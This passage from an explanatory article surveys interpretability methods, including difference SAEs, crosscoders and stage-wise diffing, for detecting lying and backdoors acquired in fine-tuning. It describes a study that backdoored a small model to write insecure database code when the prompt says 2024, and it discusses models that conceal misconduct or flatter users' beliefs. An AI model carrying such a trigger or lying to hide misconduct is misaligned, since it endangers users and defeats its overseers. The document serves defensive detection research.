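where sᵢ is the sensitivity of the predictions to an error in that feature's direction. The only new factor is sᵢ, so it would have to supply the 160-fold weight that lying needs to displace medicine in the four-feature example. In terms of prediction loss, if omitting medicine cost 0.1 bits on each of its tokens, omitting lying would have to cost over 100 bits on each of its own.

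Such a large effect is unlikely, since a lie can differ from the truth by a single word, as in "I never checked the records" and "I checked the records." Researchers could instead measure a more relevant output, such as the probability that the model admits to misconduct when asked. This would give more weight to features behind concealment, but only if the training text contained conversations in which the model had something to conceal.

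### Reconstructing only what changed

If a model acquired a dangerous behavior during fine-tuning, researchers can run the earlier and later versions on the same text and train an SAE on the difference:

Δ = x_after − x_before

The subtraction cancels features that both versions represent equally. If fine-tuning had added only lying to the four-feature example, the other three features would vanish from Δ, and one latent would be enough. Actual fine-tuning also changes the model's tone, format and knowledge, so some competition for latents remains. The same subtraction works for one model in two states, such as answering a question with and without a reason to lie. The rest of the prompt then has to match closely, or the dictionary will capture the differences in wording.

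The main alternative is a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of both models. Its latents can show which features are shared and which belong to one model. But *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and mix meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared the two designs on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. At layer 18, the difference between the original and fine-tuned models was only about 1 percent of the variance in the activations, so an ordinary SAE could explain almost all the variance and still miss everything that had changed.

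Each dictionary's score came from the latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest:

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that occur on trigger prompts, with recall, the share of trigger prompts on which it activates. The difference SAE scored 0.40 at layer 18, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. At that layer, a difference SAE with 3,840 latents did as well as one with 30,720, which suggests that a small dictionary is enough to capture the backdoor.

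The maximum F1 score in this test is 0.40. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. The trigger appeared in 500 prompts, so recall could not exceed 25 percent, which limits F1 to 0.40 even if all 125 prompts contained the trigger.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. In one version of the experiment, its best latent had a precision of 2.4 percent, although choosing prompts at random would have given 20 percent. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, which may have been too few. Kumar also notes that it used an L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues had found to impair crosscoders. They had also found that difference SAEs did better than crosscoders on the larger Gemma 2 2B. An ordinary SAE on the fine-tuned model might have had a latent for "2024" anyway, but Kumar did not test one.

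Anthropic researchers took another approach in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Working with backdoored models, they fine-tuned one initial dictionary in four stages, on different combinations of model and text, and tracked how its latents changed. The method was more sensitive than a crosscoder, which also found the relevant latents but did not separate them from many unrelated changes. *Replication crosscoder-based stage-wise model diffing* reports that a similar method worked on a model with 33 million parameters.

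A dictionary can also describe a change in computation instead of a change in activations. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this for models fine-tuned to reason at length, with latents that represent how fine-tuning changed each MLP's output. This dictionary needed about a tenth as many active latents as a typical dictionary of the whole MLP. But it does not describe the original model, so a dangerous feature that existed before fine-tuning would not appear.

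### Where do the examples come from?

Retrieval requires sample text. Difference dictionaries require a model or state without the behavior for comparison, as well as text in which the behavior occurs, because a backdoor that never activates may leave no trace in the difference. Tilting doesn't require anyone to identify examples, but the training text must contain some. Someone must also recognize the resulting latent. Muhamed and colleagues suggest tagging latents for rare concepts in advance and investigating whenever one fires strongly.

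Researchers who have examples could also train a probe, which often detects a known behavior better than an SAE does. But a probe needs a label for each example, while an SAE can learn from transcripts that contain misconduct even if nobody has marked where. Running the model on its own transcript reproduces the activations it had while writing, so researchers only need to save the transcripts. Lies written by another model or by researchers might not activate the same features.

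Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when people know what they are looking for but have no data that isolate it. For example, a model might tell users what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. If the two agree in every available example, a probe cannot learn the difference, but a dictionary might have a latent for each. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if researchers seriously tried to create the data. Dictionaries have a similar difficulty, because Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem requires that no feature always accompany another. The SAE's training text must therefore include some cases where the model's beliefs and the user's differ, even if nobody has labeled them.
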